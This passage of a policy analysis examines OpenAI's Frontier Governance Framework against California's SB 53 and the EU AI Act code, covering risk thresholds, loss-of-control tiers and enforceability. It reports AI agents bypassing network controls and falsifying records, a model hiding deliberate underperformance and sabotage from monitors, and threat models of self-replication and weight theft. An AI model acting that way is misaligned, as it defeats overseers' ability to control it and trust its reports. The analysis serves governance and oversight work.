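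The three areas that OpenAI listed in its denial are the three Tracked Categories. The spokesperson named no leader for the research categories, which are long-range autonomy, replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards and nuclear risk. Other groups may well do this work, and OpenAI's alignment researchers clearly study some of it. But a subject such as long-range autonomy, which falls between cybersecurity and alignment, is easy to overlook when each area has its own leader. OpenAI's incident report describes a similar problem in July, when recognising what the agents were doing required expertise from several specialist teams.

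## Legal duties under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's promises about its research categories were voluntary at first. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The new document restores part of what OpenAI gave up in April 2025. For example, OpenAI now has to assess the risk of losing control of a model before releasing it. But the document has no threshold for nuclear weapons, and OpenAI still decides how much risk is acceptable.

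### One document for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that California's SB 53 requires the company to publish and follow. In the EU, it is the public summary of a fuller document. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, can read that document without redactions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI signed the code, as did Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

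The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code requires every signatory to assess. Manipulation overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI removed in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. It gives no tiers for manipulation, although the code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. Either the unpublished version of the framework contains them or OpenAI isn't following the code on this point.

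OpenAI published the document on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The announcement doesn't mention an earlier version or what OpenAI had used as its statutory framework until then. OpenAI appears not to have changed the document's substance since. *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows only formatting and editorial changes in September.

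### A lower bar for harm

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits this to incidents in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
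- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law sets a far lower bar for the amount of harm than the Preparedness Framework does.

| Document | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
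| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss in one incident |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead in one incident | $1 billion in property damage or loss in one incident |

OpenAI's own threshold excludes serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the threshold in SB 53 but not the one in OpenAI's document. This difference probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI also says the document covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

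The lower threshold matters most for radiological weapons and self-replicating models, which fit poorly into the Preparedness Framework. A dirty bomb that contaminated a city centre could easily cause $1 billion in damage. A self-replicating model that funded itself through fraud could also cause that much damage, and SB 53 explicitly includes theft by false pretence. Unlike OpenAI's definition of replication, the law does not exclude hacking.

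However, OpenAI didn't lower its capability thresholds to match. The upper two tiers for cyber offence and CBRN largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI designed for much larger disasters. A model that made it somewhat easier for a trained chemist to produce a known poison would stay in the lowest tier, even if the poison could kill more than 50 people.

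### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI's definition of CBRN risk includes nuclear and radiological attacks, but its tiers barely cover them. A Tier 1 model adds little to public information or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model enables novices to create "known biological or chemical threats". A Tier 3 model either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or produces a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous new threat is a biological agent.

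The part of Tier 3 about new threats, read literally, could include a new kind of radiological weapon. But an ordinary atomic bomb or dirty bomb isn't new, so a model that enabled a novice to build one would not rate above Tier 1. OpenAI would have rated the same model High in 2023.

OpenAI justifies the gap by repeating its argument about classified knowledge. The argument is weaker here because SB 53, unlike the Preparedness Framework, doesn't require a risk to be measurable. The code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an example of a suitable test, so its drafters expected companies to work around this problem. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

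Still, neither law clearly requires a separate nuclear threshold. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches thresholds but lets the company choose them. The code treats CBRN as a single risk, so OpenAI could argue that one set of tiers is enough, even if the upper tiers mostly concern biology.

OpenAI strengthened one promise, perhaps unintentionally. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI will continue to research and develop threat models for nuclear and radiological risks, and will consult national security officials about how to assess them. This resembles OpenAI's research promise in the Preparedness Framework, but SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow the newer document. OpenAI made no equivalent promise in the Frontier Governance Framework for the other four research categories. The nuclear promise has no deadline, so to prove a violation, California would probably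 have to show that the work had nearly stopped.

### The loss-of-control tiers

The other four research categories overlap with loss of control, which OpenAI defines as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI divides this risk into three tiers. The last column below compares them with the definitions in the Preparedness Framework.

| Tier | What the model can do | Closest research categories |
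|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level; deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to | Sandbagging, when told to underperform |
| 2 | Matches a human expert on complex, sustained work; reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning | Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; works alone for long periods; is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out evasion of human control | Long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, part of replication |

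These tiers come close to the provisional levels Mowshowitz asked for in 2025. OpenAI also says in the new document that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which is the caution he wanted. But it gives this as an example of past practice and doesn't promise to do the same for autonomy or deception.

OpenAI's framework covers replication less than the other research categories. The EU code lists self-replication as a source of loss of control, along with power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. OpenAI's similar list omits all three and mentions self-improvement twice. The framework's closest reference to replication is a Tier 3 example, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". To reach Tier 3, a model must also outperform the world's leading experts, which the Critical level of 2023 did not require.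 The small Qwen models in Palisade Research's replication tests fall far short of that expert standard.

Each tier combines skill at ordinary work with skill at deception, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would rate a model that was much better at one than the other. A model that was mediocre at programming but excellent at hiding from monitors might count as Tier 1 or Tier 2.

OpenAI says that its three loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory and may evolve substantially", except for risks related to AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is also the only part of loss of control that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so OpenAI has carried that framework's division between upper and lower tiers into the legal document. However, none of the three loss-of-control tiers mentions AI research, so the published text treats self-improvement as settled without describing any levels for it.

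The code requires a company's framework to outline the safeguards needed at each tier and to estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. OpenAI's public document does neither, although the version it gives the AI Office may do both. The public document instead sets a general rule that if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model until further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". This rule applies to loss of control as well as biology, so it provides a bar on deployment that the Preparedness Framework's research categories lack. However, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it could find that a Tier 3 model meets the standard.

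The new document also omits the rule on misalignment safeguards at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so if OpenAI released a similar model today, critics would find it harder to accuse the company of breaking its statutory framework.

### Astra's tier

It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a loss-of-control tier for any model. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework in the safety overview that opens the model's system card, but doesn't assign it a loss-of-control tier there.

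Astra seems close to Tier 2, judging by the published wording. It could hide deliberate underperformance from OpenAI's monitors when told to, which goes beyond the instructed sandbagging described in Tier 1. But a specialised monitor with access to Astra's actions caught nearly all of its sabotage, so OpenAI could reasonably dispute that the model evades detection "reliably" across different methods. A published rating would show how OpenAI resolved that question and give outsiders a baseline for judging the next model.

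SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to publish the tier itself. When OpenAI releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may do this in a system card, and Astra's chapters on alignment and monitoring might meet this requirement.

### What the laws require and what they leave open

The two sets of rules cover similar steps, but the EU code is much more specific.

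| Step | SB 53 | EU code | What OpenAI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Describe and follow its approach to thresholds, including for internal use | Run tests and estimate the probability and severity of each risk | Where to set the thresholds |
| Mitigate | Describe and follow its approach to safeguards | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error | Which safeguards to use and what is acceptable |
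| Report | Publish summaries with each new model; send the state summaries on internal use, normally every three months | Give the AI Office a full report by the time of release | How much the public sees, within limits |
| Update | Review the framework yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Assess the framework at least yearly; normally update reports on the most capable models every six months | What the new rules say |

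Several parts of the code relate directly to the research categories. Its definition of deception includes a model noticing a test and underperforming, and companies must run their tests in ways that minimise this risk. Companies must also protect against a model stealing its own weights, which the code treats as an insider threat. Reports to the AI Office must cover major changes in risk. One of the code's examples, a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read, is very close to Astra's reduced monitorability.

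The code is also stricter about outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test for each systemic risk, unless they can't find such evaluators or the model is no riskier than one already assessed. OpenAI's document says only that the company "may" seek outside input. The code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days, but Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. This alone doesn't prove that OpenAI fell short, because other organisations also tested Astra. But Apollo's work covered deception, the area where OpenAI most needed an independent opinion.

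Both sets of rules require companies to report some incidents even if no one has been hurt. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it learns that its model was involved. SB 53's 15-day rule covers the injuries and catastrophic harm that KQED described, but it also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Such deception is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

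The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because the agents got around OpenAI's network controls and falsified some records during a test of hacking skill that wasn't designed to elicit deception. OpenAI could reply that bypassing a control isn't the same as deceiving the company, and that none of the falsified records it found had reached its monitors.

### Whether a regulator can enforce the Preparedness Framework

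SB 53 penalises a company that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. On this view, the promise to study sandbagging or replication is voluntary, and California can't penalise OpenAI merely for breaking it.

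The case for enforcing the Preparedness Framework starts with the law's definition of a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework fits that description, and OpenAI says that it and the Frontier Governance Framework "together" describe the company's practices. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. If a company could choose which of its safety policies the law covered, it could put its serious commitments in one document and submit a weaker one to the state.

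For models released since May, OpenAI probably has the better argument. The law requires a company to publish a framework, which OpenAI has done, but the law doesn't turn every related policy into a legal duty. The reference to the appendix might make the governance rules there enforceable, but the research promises are in a different part of the Preparedness Framework.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, by contrast, either the Preparedness Framework was its statutory framework or OpenAI needed to have published another document that was. In the response that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's interpretation of the Preparedness Framework but didn't argue that the document fell outside SB 53. This supports the group's assumption that the law covered it at the time.

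SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This rule applies regardless of which document is the statutory one. If OpenAI stopped all research on replication, the broken promise might not violate the law, but telling the public that the research was continuing could. The rule could also apply to OpenAI's claims that it follows the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still makes such claims, and in September it cited the framework when it explained why it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

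Such a case would be difficult without inside information. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, who alone can sue for the law's penalties. Even if a court treated the research promises as binding, it would find little to enforce because OpenAI worded them loosely.

Gallagher criticised this kind of arrangement before OpenAI adopted it. Anthropic had published a separate compliance document just before SB 53 took effect, and Gallagher argued that this created a "dual-track system" that left the detailed promises unenforceable and let the state enforce only vague ones. She wrote that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied because the document was easy to comply with. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers the law's flexibility a possible strength because the technology changes too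 quickly for legislators to set good standards.

Gallagher's criticism applies well to OpenAI's safeguards, since the legally enforceable Frontier Governance Framework drops most of the specific protections in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. It applies less well to the research categories, because for autonomy and deception the Governance Framework adds tiers, testing before release and a general bar on unacceptable risk.

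The AI Act itself requires OpenAI to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the EU's AI Office can ask what OpenAI has done about self-replication without relying on either document or proving that the company broke a promise. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, test models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which could far exceed SB 53's penalties.

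The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions, and it may lack the staff to do much more. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says the unit responsible for the most advanced models is small and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. But he adds that when a company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. If the AI Office found OpenAI's work on replication inadequate, OpenAI could offer to run specified tests by a certain date, and the Commission could make that commitment binding.
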